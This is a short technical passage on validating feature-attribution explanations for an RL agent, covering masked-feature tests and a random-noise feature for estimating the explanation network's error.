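How the user hides the feature also matters. Running the masked policy from the explanation checks the calculation, but it can't show whether the agent would act that way in a real failure. A test for a frozen camera should repeat the camera's last image. To find out what a different reading would do, the user should change the reading and run the agent.

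To estimate the error in a trained explanation network, the user can add a feature whose value is a new coin toss at every step and that the agent ignores. The exact share of this feature is 0. If the network gives it 0.05, shares of about that size for real features could be due to error alone.
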